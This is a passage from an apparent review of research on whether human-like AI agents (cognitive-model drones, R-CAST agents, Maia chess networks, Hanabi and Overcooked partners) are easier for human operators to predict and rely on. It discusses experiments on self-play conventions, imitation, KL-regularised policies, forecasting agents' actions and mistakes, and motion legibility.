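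The person in the mixed teams only had to press a button showing how the enemy was moving. The researchers left this to people because people are generally better than software at spatial reasoning. But it was the part of the job most like recognising a type of fire, so the experiment did not test whether the software could do this kind of recognition.

In *Human-Agent Collaboration for Time Stressed Multi-Context Decision Making*, Fan, McNeese and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 26 US Army officer cadets and four sergeants. They compared ten pairs of people with ten people who each worked with two agents. In the pairs, one person processed intelligence reports and the other decided which threats (roadside bombs, crowds and insurgents) to deal with and sent out units. In the mixed teams, one agent processed the reports and another advised the person sending out units.

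Every team played nine ten-minute scenarios. The researchers varied task complexity, with 6, 9 or 12 threats active at once, and context switching, with new reports every 15, 10 or 5 seconds that often moved attention to a different type of threat. People also had to mark any schools, hospitals or religious buildings near a target before acting. These are the averages over the three switching speeds:

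| Active threats | Performance index: pairs | Performance index: with agents | Building checks missed: pairs | Building checks missed: with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 48% | 31% |
| 9 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 61% | 26% |
| 12 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 54% | 38% |

The teams with agents did better overall (p = 0.025). Faster switching hurt both kinds of team about equally, but the agents' advantage shrank as the number of threats grew. The sizes of these differences are hard to interpret because the printed index divides by the number of threats a team dealt with, which would penalise teams for dealing with more. This may be a misprint. *RPD-Enabled Agents Teaming with Humans for Multi-Context Decision Making* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2006) seems to describe the same experiment and reports an advantage for the agents on the plain total value of the threats handled.

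They also give some idea of where the advantage came from. People with agents issued 32.5 tasks per session on average, compared with 23.7 for the pairs, and broke the rule of using the closest units about half as often. But the advice on moving busy units did not come from recognition. When a new target $t$ needed more units than were free, the agent considered taking some from a current task $T$ and gave the move a score:

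$$V(t,T) = \frac{\text{value of } t}{\text{weighted number of units } t \text{ needs}} \times \frac{\text{time before } t \text{ disappears}}{\text{distance from } t \text{ to the farthest unit on } T}$$

The agent then calculated the same score for the target those units were already handling, and treated the units as available if the new target's score was high enough by comparison. So it compared the values of two options, which Klein's commanders hardly ever did. No team worked with another kind of agent, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from recognition and how much from having a fast assistant.

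These R-CAST experiments all measured team performance, not how well people predicted an agent or how much they trusted it. The last two columns of the table come closest to evidence about reliance. From 9 to 12 threats, the pairs missed fewer building checks, while people with agents missed more. Fan and colleagues believe these people relied too much on the advising agent, which marked nearby buildings from reports that could be several seconds old. The participants did not know that the agent ignored this delay.

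That may be right, but overload could produce the same pattern, since people with agents issued more tasks and had less time to check each one. Fan and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by counting how often people accepted the agent's right and wrong recommendations. Even with 12 threats, people with agents missed fewer checks than the pairs, so relying on the agent may have been reasonable.

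### When recognition deserves trust

In 2009 Klein, who has spent much of his career studying the successes of expert intuition, published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who spent much of his studying its failures. They reported that they had tried to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. They conclude that an expert's recognition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for cues to reliably predict what happens next, and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

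Firefighting meets the first condition fairly well, and an experienced commander meets the second. Predicting the price of a single stock fails the first, however long somebody practises. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people tend to feel sure when the evidence is consistent, even if it is weak.

An R-CAST agent starts with experience supplied by human experts, so the second condition applies mainly to those experts. In the larger experiment, three experts helped design the scenarios and the agents' knowledge. The developers also learned from watching the human pairs play the same nine scenarios, so the agents faced only familiar scenarios.

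An expert can notice that a case is unfamiliar, an ability that is hard to program and that Kahneman and Klein count as a mark of real expertise. The commanders at the pumping station knew they were lost. "Our heads were like stone", one said. They spent a day planning and brought in consultants who had fought such fires before. An agent that simply took the best match would probably have found one, because the fire would have shared a few cues with one in its memory.

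Fan and colleagues suggest letting a human partner adjust the match threshold so that the agent could treat a poor match as an unfamiliar situation, but the partner would have to know where to set it. Expectancies also offer some protection if the developers thought of the right ones. In the house with the basement fire, an agent could have noticed that something was wrong if it expected water to reduce the flames, but it would have kept spraying if its only expectancies concerned the wind and the neighbouring houses.

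Kahneman and Klein want people to keep supervising algorithms that replace human judgement, but note that people become less watchful when an algorithm is in charge. A high count of matching cues could make people even less watchful, because it can mislead them as an expert's confidence can. Suppose the convoy agent's developers add "the shops are shut" to its cues for an ambush. On a public holiday, the shops are shut and the street is empty for the same harmless reason, but the agent counts two cues. An operator who knows it is a holiday would expect the convoy to wait, and she would be wrong unless the agent also had information about holidays.

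## How learned policies decide, with and without human data

An R-CAST agent works from cues that an operator could read, and an IBL agent works from a record of past cases, but an end-to-end learned policy has neither. The network in the second search drone takes in numbers from the camera and the position sensor, combines them with a large set of adjustable weights, and produces a probability for each possible turn. Whatever the drone learned in its simulated floods is stored only in those weights, and a person can rarely interpret a single weight.

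Reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial and error. At first they are random, so the drone flies more or less at random. The training program gives each run a reward, such as a point for every survivor found, and adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward than usual become more likely. It repeats this over a very large number of runs. The aim is the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

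$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the many ways a run can turn out. The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a survivor found after 100 steps adds only 0.37 points, so the drone learns to hurry.

The formula doesn't refer to people, so if two ways of flying earn the same reward, training may produce either, including one that no person would choose. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that a car whose only goal is to arrive safely may learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

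### Self-play and private conventions

To learn a task that involves a partner or an opponent by trial and error, an agent must practice with one millions of times. In self-play, the partner or opponent is a copy of the agent that improves as the agent does. Self-play produced superhuman performance in chess and Go.

Training without human data works less well for cooperation than for competition. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent that expects a perfect opponent can only gain from the opponent's mistakes. It expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes one. In the cooperative game, an agent that expects a perfect partner aims for 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1.

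Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) used a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob, who can't see it, guesses which it is. The pair earns 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Bob can see a light bulb that Alice can turn on or leave off. Alice can also spend 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and earn half a point.

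Pairs trained by self-play learned to use the bulb, which doesn't reduce their score. In some training runs "on" came to mean cat, and in others dog. Either code earns the full 10 points with the partner who learned it. But when Hu and colleagues paired each Alice with the Bobs from other runs, about half the pairs earned 10 points and the others lost 10. The average was roughly zero, which is worse than ending the game immediately. A person in Bob's place would do no better, because she might guess that the bulb meant something but couldn't work out what.

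The card game Hanabi has the same problem on a larger scale. Players cooperate to lay down cards in order from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for at most 25 points, and they can see everyone's cards except their own. A hint points out every card of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Hints are scarce, so players use each one to convey more than its literal meaning. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) reports that even beginners will play a card they know only partly, because they infer that their partner had a reason for pointing it out. Self-play agents invent codes that are harder to infer. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

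### Removing arbitrary conventions without human data

One remedy is to make arbitrary codes useless during training. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and must match. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so two agents from separate runs would match about one time in nine. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) proposed training each agent with a partner that sees the interchangeable labels shuffled. The agents then can't tell the nine equal levers apart, so they learn to choose the tenth.

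Shuffling can't remove every private code, because some don't depend on interchangeable labels. In off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues proposed, the agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, but plans ahead as if both of them will follow the policy it is learning.

In the game with the bulb, a random Alice would turn on the light as often for a cat as for a dog, so Bob would learn nothing from the light. A guess would be worth zero on average, so he would take the half point. For Alice, using the bulb is therefore worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes the barrier. Agents that trained this way earned 5 points both with their own partners and with partners from other runs. This is half of what a shared code would earn, but the partners did not have to agree on a code.

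Researchers can then repeat the procedure. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them, a level 3 agent assumes level 2, and so on. Each level adds some inference about why the partner acted. Hu and colleagues tested the results in two-player Hanabi, including with a network that they had trained to copy human games:

| Training method | Score with its own copy | Score with an agent from another run | Score with the copy of human play |
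|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 24.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Other-play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

The SAD agents used a different type of network, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but their fall from 24.0 to 2.5 is too large for that to matter much. Level 4 loses almost nothing with an unfamiliar partner trained by the same method, but it still loses about 7 points with the copy of human play. Some of that loss may be because the copy is a weak player.

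In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) compared the conventions themselves. For each card played, they calculated how likely it was to fail given only what the hints literally revealed, and subtracted the actual failure rate. A large gap suggests that partners were conveying more than the hints' literal content. The gap was 1.6 percentage points for level 1, 21.7 for level 5 and 26.2 for people in 425 online games. In common situations, higher-level agents and people used similar conventions, although the agents had never seen a human game.

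The people and the Level 5 agent differed most when a hint about one card meant that the partner should play another. People sometimes played a card that no hint had touched, right after a colour hint about a different card. Based on the literal information alone, 70 percent of these plays should have failed, but only 6 percent did. Level 5 rarely made such plays. The people came from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so a newcomer might understand these hints no better than the agent did. An experienced player who expected the agent to understand them would be wrong, even if it had handled simpler hints well.

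### Imitating people's choices

The most direct way to make a policy act like a person is imitation. Researchers collect situations and the action a person took in each, then adjust a network until it gives those actions a high probability. The best-known example is Maia, a set of nine chess networks that McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). The networks cover ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each was trained on games between players of similar strength. Ordinary chess programs search through future moves for the best one, while Maia predicts the move a person would make in the current position, without searching.

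*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that Maia correctly predicted 51 to 53 percent of moves, depending on the rating. That is far above chance, since a player has over 30 legal moves on average. No model could reach 100 percent, because players of equal strength often choose differently in the same position. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found that Maia had most of the human biases tested, but not people's reluctance to move pieces backwards.

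Later versions of Maia imitate human players more precisely. Maia-2 (2024) is a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, which was trained on fast online games played between January 2023 and July 2025. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. Networks can also imitate individual players. *Matilda* reports that adapting the original Maia to one player improved its predictions by 4 to 5 percentage points but required at least 5,000 of that player's games, while a newer method, Maia4All, needs only about 20.

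Imitating people doesn't reliably reproduce their playing strength. According to Jacob and colleagues, the weakest Maia networks seem to play better than the people they copy when the networks stick to the most likely moves, because individual players' odd mistakes average out. The strongest network plays clearly worse than 1900-rated players except in the fastest games, perhaps because those players plan ahead and Maia does not. A network that imitates a group can therefore have the group's habits without playing quite like any of its members.

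### Training with a human-like partner

An agent can also learn to work with people without learning to act like them. Carroll and colleagues tried this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver soup. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people and trained a network to copy the players. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with the copy as its partner, rewarding it for making and delivering soup but not for resembling a person.

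Sixty people then each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with the copy scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents would usually go only one way round and kept bumping into people until the person gave way. The agent trained with the copy could lead or follow.

Carroll and colleagues think it unlikely that training with a clumsy partner helps simply by preparing an agent for more situations, whether or not the partner resembles a person. Agents that trained with a varied population of other agents had the same trouble as the self-play agents. The researchers also noticed that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, for example by keeping out of the way of one that always took the same route to deliver soup. This fits the rival view, since people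 could learn to predict a rigid, rather unhuman habit by watching the agent.

Kantack (2021) moved away from human play more deliberately in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*. His Hanabi agent scores each possible action on 12 factors, such as the chance that a card is playable, and multiplies each factor by a weight. He first set the weights to match 376 of his own decisions and reached 64 percent agreement. That figure is probably a little high, because he used the same decisions to choose the weights. He then searched for weights that helped the agent score well with the human-like version as its partner.

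The resulting agent was less like him. It gave much more weight to discarding safe cards, probably so that its partner would need to discard less, and it avoided hints that singled out unplayable cards. It won a contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, averaging 16.5 points with 21 people it had never played with, about 4 points more than an off-belief agent. An operator could also read its policy, because it is a weighted list of factors rather than an end-to-end network.

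In chess, too, the stronger player is not always the better partner. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) tested agents in versions of chess in which a strong program shares a side with a weaker one. Agents designed to allow for the partner's mistakes beat a leading program based on AlphaZero, although they were weaker at ordinary chess. The partners were chess programs, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would find these agents easier to predict.

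Recent work tries to get the same benefits without human data. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) trains with many simulated partners, sorts them into types, and keeps estimating which type its current partner is. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue that simulated partners can never cover everything people do, and add a reward for actions that give teammates something useful to do next. Such agents may be good partners but still hard to predict, because their choices depend on what they infer about the person.

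### Penalising distance from a human policy

Designers can combine reward with imitation. Jacob and colleagues start with an anchor policy $\tau$, a network that imitates people, and then look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The first term, $u(\pi)$, is the expected reward. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the agent chooses each action $a$ as often as people do and grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely take. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward the agent gives up to act like people. For a single decision in which each action has a known reward $u(a)$, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$.

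Suppose people steer a drone along the street 90 percent of the time and over the rooftops 10 percent, but the rooftop route earns one more point. If $\lambda$ is 10, the drone takes the rooftops 11 percent of the time. If $\lambda$ is 1, it does so 23 percent of the time, and if $\lambda$ is 0.25, 86 percent. With no penalty, it would always take the rooftops. For any $\lambda$, the drone departs furthest from human habits where doing so earns the most extra points. An operator who had watched it make ordinary, human-looking choices might therefore be surprised when a less human choice earned many more points.

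An agent can stay close to human play without becoming weaker. In the seven-player strategy game Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues found that an agent with $\lambda$ at 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, the agent scored about 5 percent more than one with no penalty and also predicted human moves better.

In chess, adding a search through future moves to Maia raised its accuracy in predicting 1900-rated players from 53.2 to 54.3 percent and made it much stronger. The search method works approximately like the same penalty. For 1100-rated players, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. This fits the idea that stronger players plan more, and suggests that adding a step people take can bring an agent's choices closer to theirs. But the search follows its own formula and may examine moves very differently from how a person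 would.

Cornelisse and colleagues applied the idea to simulated driving in 2026. Their car learned from about 60 years of simulated self-play, with a penalty for departing from a network that had imitated only 30 minutes of human driving. They then tested it in short scenes in which all the other road users repeated movements recorded from real traffic:

| Result | No human data | 30 minutes of human data |
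|---|---|---|
| Caused a collision | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached the goal without colliding or leaving the road | 96.7% | 96.8% |

Training with human data reduced collisions but left the overall success rate almost unchanged, because the car left the road more often. Cars trained with human data kept a greater distance from others and gave way more, and they took an average of 64 steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for cars trained without it. Their collisions were also milder, with 2 percent of the crashes they caused involving a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23 percent without human data.

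A rival network that learned mainly by imitation, from 52 days of driving, was the most human-like on a standard measure of realism but not the safest, causing collisions in 1.6 percent of scenes. The recorded road users couldn't react to the car, and nobody had to predict what it would do, so the study can't show whether more human-like driving would help people on the road.

### Human choices without human steps

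These methods all change what an agent does, but none requires it to make decisions as people do. Maia-2 shows how much an agent's behavior and its decision process can differ. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million positions in which the network makes a serious mistake when set to imitate weak players but finds the best move when set to imitate strong ones. They tested whether the network stops representing the important features of the board at the weaker settings.

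Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal numbers. The classifiers were right about 96 percent of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed between the weakest and strongest settings. The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns those internal numbers into a choice of move. At the weakest settings, the retrained network chose the best move 83 percent of the time, up from 14 percent. The original network already contained much of the information needed for a good move, but it chose the weak player's move.

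Beginners often lose a queen because they didn't see the threat. If this is right, Maia-2 makes the same mistake for a different reason. But the study didn't test what beginners notice, and some may see a threat and fail to act on it, so the evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about the network. Retraining the last layer may also have taught the network something new. Still, the results make it hard to infer a human-like process from human-like mistakes.

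The difference matters to an operator because the two kinds of agent could respond differently to help. Pointing out the threat might save the beginner's queen, but the network already has that information. A human-like decision process also does not guarantee human-like behavior. In the grid game, the equal-credit IBL agent, which followed a theory of human memory, took winding paths that people avoided.

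A comparison of cognitive and learned agents therefore has to specify whether it varies resemblance in process or in behaviour. To isolate process, a researcher could train a network to copy the cognitive drone's choices, using the same flight history as input, and ask operators to predict what each drone will do. If the network copied those choices well, any difference in the predictions would have to come from what operators knew or believed about how each drone worked. To isolate behaviour, the researcher could compare two networks trained by the same method with different values of $\lambda$.

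The cognitive drone and one trained by self-play would differ in both decision process and behaviour, and probably in the information available for display. If operators predicted the cognitive drone better, that might only be because the other had learned private conventions through self-play. Off-belief learning can remove such conventions without any theory of human thought.

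## Whether people can foresee what a human-like agent will do

The case for human-like agents rests on the assumption that an operator can predict an agent by considering what she would do in its place, and that she will be right if the agent decides as she does. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether people predict even each other this way. The two main accounts of how people do it lead to different expectations about the cognitive drone.

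### Simulation and theory

On the simulation account, people use their own minds as a model of someone else's. To predict how a colleague will drive home, the operator imagines being in his position, with his destination and his knowledge of the traffic. She then chooses a route as if she were making the drive and predicts that he will take it, so she doesn't need to know how decisions work.

According to the theory account, a person predicts what an agent will do by applying generalisations she has learned, such as that drivers avoid roadworks or that a particular colleague always buys petrol on Fridays. She doesn't have to resemble the agent to do this.

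Much of the evidence for simulation concerns movement. *Perspective taking in language* describes common coding, the theory that people represent the actions they plan and the actions they see in the same way. In one supporting experiment, people were worse at seeing a left- or right-pointing arrow while they pressed the button on the side it pointed to. *Joint Action*, a review of how people coordinate, reports that expert footballers predict the direction of a kick from the kicker's body better than novices do. In *Shared Mechanisms in the Estimation of Self-Generated Actions*, Ikegami and Ganesh (2017) studied darts experts to test whether people predict others' throws with parts of the mental model they use for their own.

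Another possible explanation for the footballers' skill is that experts have watched far more kicks than novices and so have a better theory of them. It is also unclear how far findings about predicting where a ball will go apply to predicting which district a drone will search next.

Some research fits the theory account better. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) relies on psychologists' principle of rational action, that people expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently. Infants show surprise when an action doesn't fit its goal, and people apply the principle to robots too. They need to know the robot's goal and have some idea of what counts as efficient, but the robot's mind doesn't have to work like theirs. A supporter of simulation could reply that people find the efficient route by planning it themselves. Most people probably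 use both theory and simulation.

If operators predict an agent's behavior by mentally simulating its decisions, a human-like decision process should help, but only if they start from the right inputs. For a drone that uses instance-based learning (IBL), those inputs are the drone's memories rather than the operators' own.

If operators use a theory to predict what an agent will do, a human-like decision process does not help in itself. They will predict the agent well if it fits generalisations they already have, or if it has regularities they can learn quickly. Since most people's generalisations about decisions come from other people, human-like behaviour might make an agent easier to predict at first, whatever process produces it.

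Even on the simulation account, a forecast is correct if it matches the agent's choice, however the agent made that choice. If a network is trained to copy the cognitive drone, the difference in their decision processes can affect how accurately people forecast their choices only where the copy is imperfect. This is most likely in situations that were not in the network's training, so a test of whether a human-like process helps people predict an agent should include many of them.

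The two accounts also predict different errors. An operator who simulates should err towards what she would have done, while one who relies on a theory should err towards what such agents usually do. A researcher could tell these errors apart by asking people to make each decision themselves before they forecast the agent's.

### The ceiling on prediction

An agent that varies its choices limits how often people can predict it correctly, whatever method they use. Suppose an agent takes its most likely action 70 percent of the time in some situation. An observer who sees only the situation does best by predicting that action every time, and she will be right 70 percent of the time. If the agent has only two options and she guesses each one as often as the agent chooses it, she will be right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

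Over many situations, the highest accuracy she can reach is

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\max_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $p(s)$ is how often situation $s$ comes up and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent then takes action $a$. A fixed rule assigns one action to each situation, so its ceiling is 100 percent. *Learning Sharing Behaviors with Arbitrary Numbers of Agents* (2018) found the expected pattern when a program did the forecasting: its accuracy depended on how random the observed agent was.

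The highest accuracy people can achieve falls quickly when they have to forecast several steps. If an agent has a 70 percent chance of taking its most likely action at each of five independent steps, it takes the most likely action at all five only 17 percent of the time.

Noise and the effect of recency both limit how accurately people can predict an agent that faithfully copies human decision-making. Recency made the drone in the earlier example switch from the river to the road although neither route had changed. Suppose a drone without any noise takes the river on 70 percent of its trips because of what it happens to remember each time. An observer who can't see its memories can again predict only 70 percent of its trips correctly. Individual differences have the same effect. If seven drones in a fleet of ten have learned to prefer the river and three the road, someone who can't tell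 the drones apart will be wrong about three trips in ten.

Better information would help with some of this. A name painted on each drone would let the operator learn its habits, and a display of its memories could show both its habits and an approaching switch. Noise is harder to deal with, because nobody can foresee a random draw the drone has not yet made. The drone could make the draw early and show the operator its choice. Alternatively, the designer could set the noise to zero, but that would make the drone less like a person.

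*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) suggests how much the type of information matters, although the forecasters were again programs. They could use an agent's internal state or run the agent forward in a simulated world. Internal plans were particularly useful for predicting agents that plan explicitly. Simulation worked well when the simulated world was accurate and less well when it wasn't. A person who simulates an agent from the wrong inputs would presumably also predict it less well.

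The ceiling argument is sound, but it doesn't show that human-like agents are harder to predict in practice, because it concerns the best possible observer and an operator may do far worse. Suppose an operator forecasts a human-like drone correctly 65 percent of the time, where the ceiling is 70 percent, and a network correctly 40 percent of the time, where the ceiling is 100 percent. She predicts the human-like drone better despite its lower ceiling. If she starts with an advantage in predicting human-like behaviour, I would expect her forecasts to be more accurate for that drone at first, then more accurate for a drone that follows a simple fixed rule as she learns the rule. An experiment that measured forecasts only once could miss this change.

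### Forecasting a learned agent's next move

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested how close people come to the best possible accuracy when predicting a learned agent's actions. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had not studied computer science or taken a course in AI. The agent played a simple war game, attacking one of four quadrants of a map each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends were damaged. After training on 30,000 games, it always took the action with the highest estimated value, with no randomness, so the best possible accuracy was 100 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent.

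At each of 14 decision points, people predicted what the agent would attack and then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation. A second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the scene that most affected the agent's reward estimates. A third saw bars that broke each estimate down into types of reward, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. A fourth saw both the maps and the bars. The explanations came after each prediction, so they could only help people predict later decisions.

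Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. At four decision points, at least three quarters of the people given no explanations predicted correctly. But at two others, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, and no group did better than chance. At another, 77 percent of people predicted wrongly when the agent attacked an enemy fort while an enemy tank was threatening a friend.

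Their reasons fit both accounts of prediction. One person expected the agent to attack the tank because it "poses the greatest threat" to allies, and that person might well have chosen the same way. Another expected the same attack because the tank had the lowest health. That looks more like a learned rule, and the same rule gave the right answer at a different decision point.

Part of the agent's reasoning had no obvious human counterpart. It predicted heavy penalties for hitting friends even when it was attacking enemies. During training it had sometimes chosen actions at random, so its estimates allowed for random attacks on friends that it no longer made. Only eight people noticed the predicted penalties, and all of them had seen the reward bars. People would be unlikely to discover this by asking themselves what they would do.

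Being able to describe how an agent works is weak evidence that someone can predict what it will do. At the end of the study, people who had seen both explanations described how the agent worked significantly better than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). But at three decision points, the group with both explanations made the worst forecasts and the group with neither made the best. Some people with both explanations tried to take everything into account, while people with neither could get the right answer from a simple rule.

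Fourteen decisions may have been too few for people to learn to predict the agent, and Anderson and colleagues tested only one. Still, their results show that removing randomness isn't enough to make an agent predictable. The results also offer some indirect support for human-like agents, since people did worst when the agent's choice went against their intuitions, and an agent that behaved more like a person might surprise them less often.

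*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a similar sequence. People predicted which direction a learned agent would take, saw the answer and, in some groups, read an explanation. The researchers also changed how the objects in the game looked, presumably so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about them. One explanation described dangerous obstacles below the agent and included the words "going up feels safer". Such wording makes a learned policy sound human without changing how it decides, so a study comparing cognitive and learned agents would have to use the same wording in the explanations for both.

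### Forecasting an agent's mistakes

To know when to rely on an agent, an operator has to foresee its mistakes as well as its actions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn an agent's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Online workers watched objects go past on an assembly line while an AI system called Marvin judged whether each was defective. For every object, a worker could accept Marvin's judgement or press a button to compute the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while computing earned nothing.

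Bansal and colleagues assigned the defects at random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves and could only learn to recognise when Marvin would fail. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour was irrelevant.

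Workers earned more when a single combination of features, such as "red and square", described all of Marvin's mistakes than when it took two combinations. They generally earned less when the objects had more features. The researchers then made the mistakes less consistent:

| Marvin's error rate inside the boundary | Error rate outside it | Workers' choices over time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Improved towards 100% correct |
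| 85% | 0% | Improved, but less easily |
| 70% | 0% | Improved, but many workers distrusted Marvin when he was right |
| 85% | 15% | Stayed close to 50% correct |

The last row suggests that people struggle to learn where an agent fails if it also makes occasional mistakes everywhere else. But the payments may account for part of the result. Accepting pays only if Marvin is right more than 80 percent of the time. Outside the boundary in the last row, Marvin was right 85 percent of the time, so accepting earned an average of 1 cent per object, compared with 4 cents in the other rows. A worker who had learned the boundary perfectly would have lost little by computing every answer. Each condition also had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some who were trying but found the task hard.

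These results matter for cognitive agents because noise and recency would make an agent's mistakes inconsistent. An IBL drone might choose badly in a street one day and well in the same street the next, so its operator could find the mistakes hard to learn even if most of the drone's choices looked familiar. The convoy agent that mistook a public holiday for an ambush would make a more consistent mistake, and an operator could learn to override it on holidays. So the two cognitive theories in this literature may affect reliance quite differently.

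Bansal and colleagues add that an agent can look random to someone who can't see all the features it uses. If Marvin's mistakes depended consistently on an object's weight, which workers couldn't see, the mistakes would still look random to them. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors, so conclusions about them still depend heavily on this one set of experiments.

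More recently, *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) tested how well people predict a player's moves in a grid world, in order to compare them with forecasting programs. Participants watched three runs by a player and the first twenty steps of another, then predicted the next five steps. The player was a person in one experiment and a scripted agent in another, which moved between a set of states by fixed rules. The same format would suit a comparison of cognitive and learned agents, because the three earlier runs give everyone the same chance to learn the agent's habits. Neither experiment included a cognitive model, and a human player cannot substitute for one, since a model may reproduce only some of what makes people predictable to each other.

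### Fitting a known goal and revealing an unknown one

So far, predicting an agent has meant naming its next action, but an operator may instead want to know its goal. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) separated two properties that people often confuse. They call motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently.

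Dragan and Srinivasa give both properties a mathematical form. They assume that an observer expects the robot to keep some cost $C$ low, such as the length of its path. The predictability of a path $\xi$ is then $e^{-C[\xi]}$, so longer paths are less predictable. For legibility, they calculate how probable each goal is, given the path so far. If one counts only the cheapest way to reach each goal, the calculation reduces to

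$$P(G \mid \text{path from } S \text{ to } Q) \;\propto\; P(G)\,e^{V_G(S) - V_G(Q)}$$

where $P(G)$ is how likely goal $G$ seemed beforehand and $V_G(X)$ is the lowest cost of reaching it from point $X$. A goal becomes more probable as the robot gets closer to it.

Suppose two roofs stand 200 metres apart, a kilometre north of a drone and equally far from it, and the cost is distance in units of 100 metres. If the drone flies straight to the right-hand roof, an observer who follows this formula will be only 55 percent sure of its goal when it is halfway there. If it swings out to the right, and is 200 metres right of centre at halfway instead of 50, she will be 68 percent sure. The second path is more legible, but it is less predictable because it is about 43 metres longer.

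Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction with 432 people, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some people knew the goal and drew the path they expected, then watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well the motion matched. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

Paths designed to be legible helped people identify the goal sooner, although the effect was small and weakest for the human arm. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations of human motion that even slightly odd movement makes them less confident. The direct path matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB, where some people drew straight lines and others drew something like the exaggerated path.

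The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, and got five different answers. One thought its big hand would knock over the other object, one thought it would be more careful than a person, and one thought it wasn't flexible enough to reach straight across. The others expected it to grasp the bottle from above or to push against the other object for support. This is a very small sample, but the answers suggest a problem for agents that are only partly human-like. People agreed fairly well about how a dot and a human arm would move, but they had to guess which human habits a robot with arms shared.

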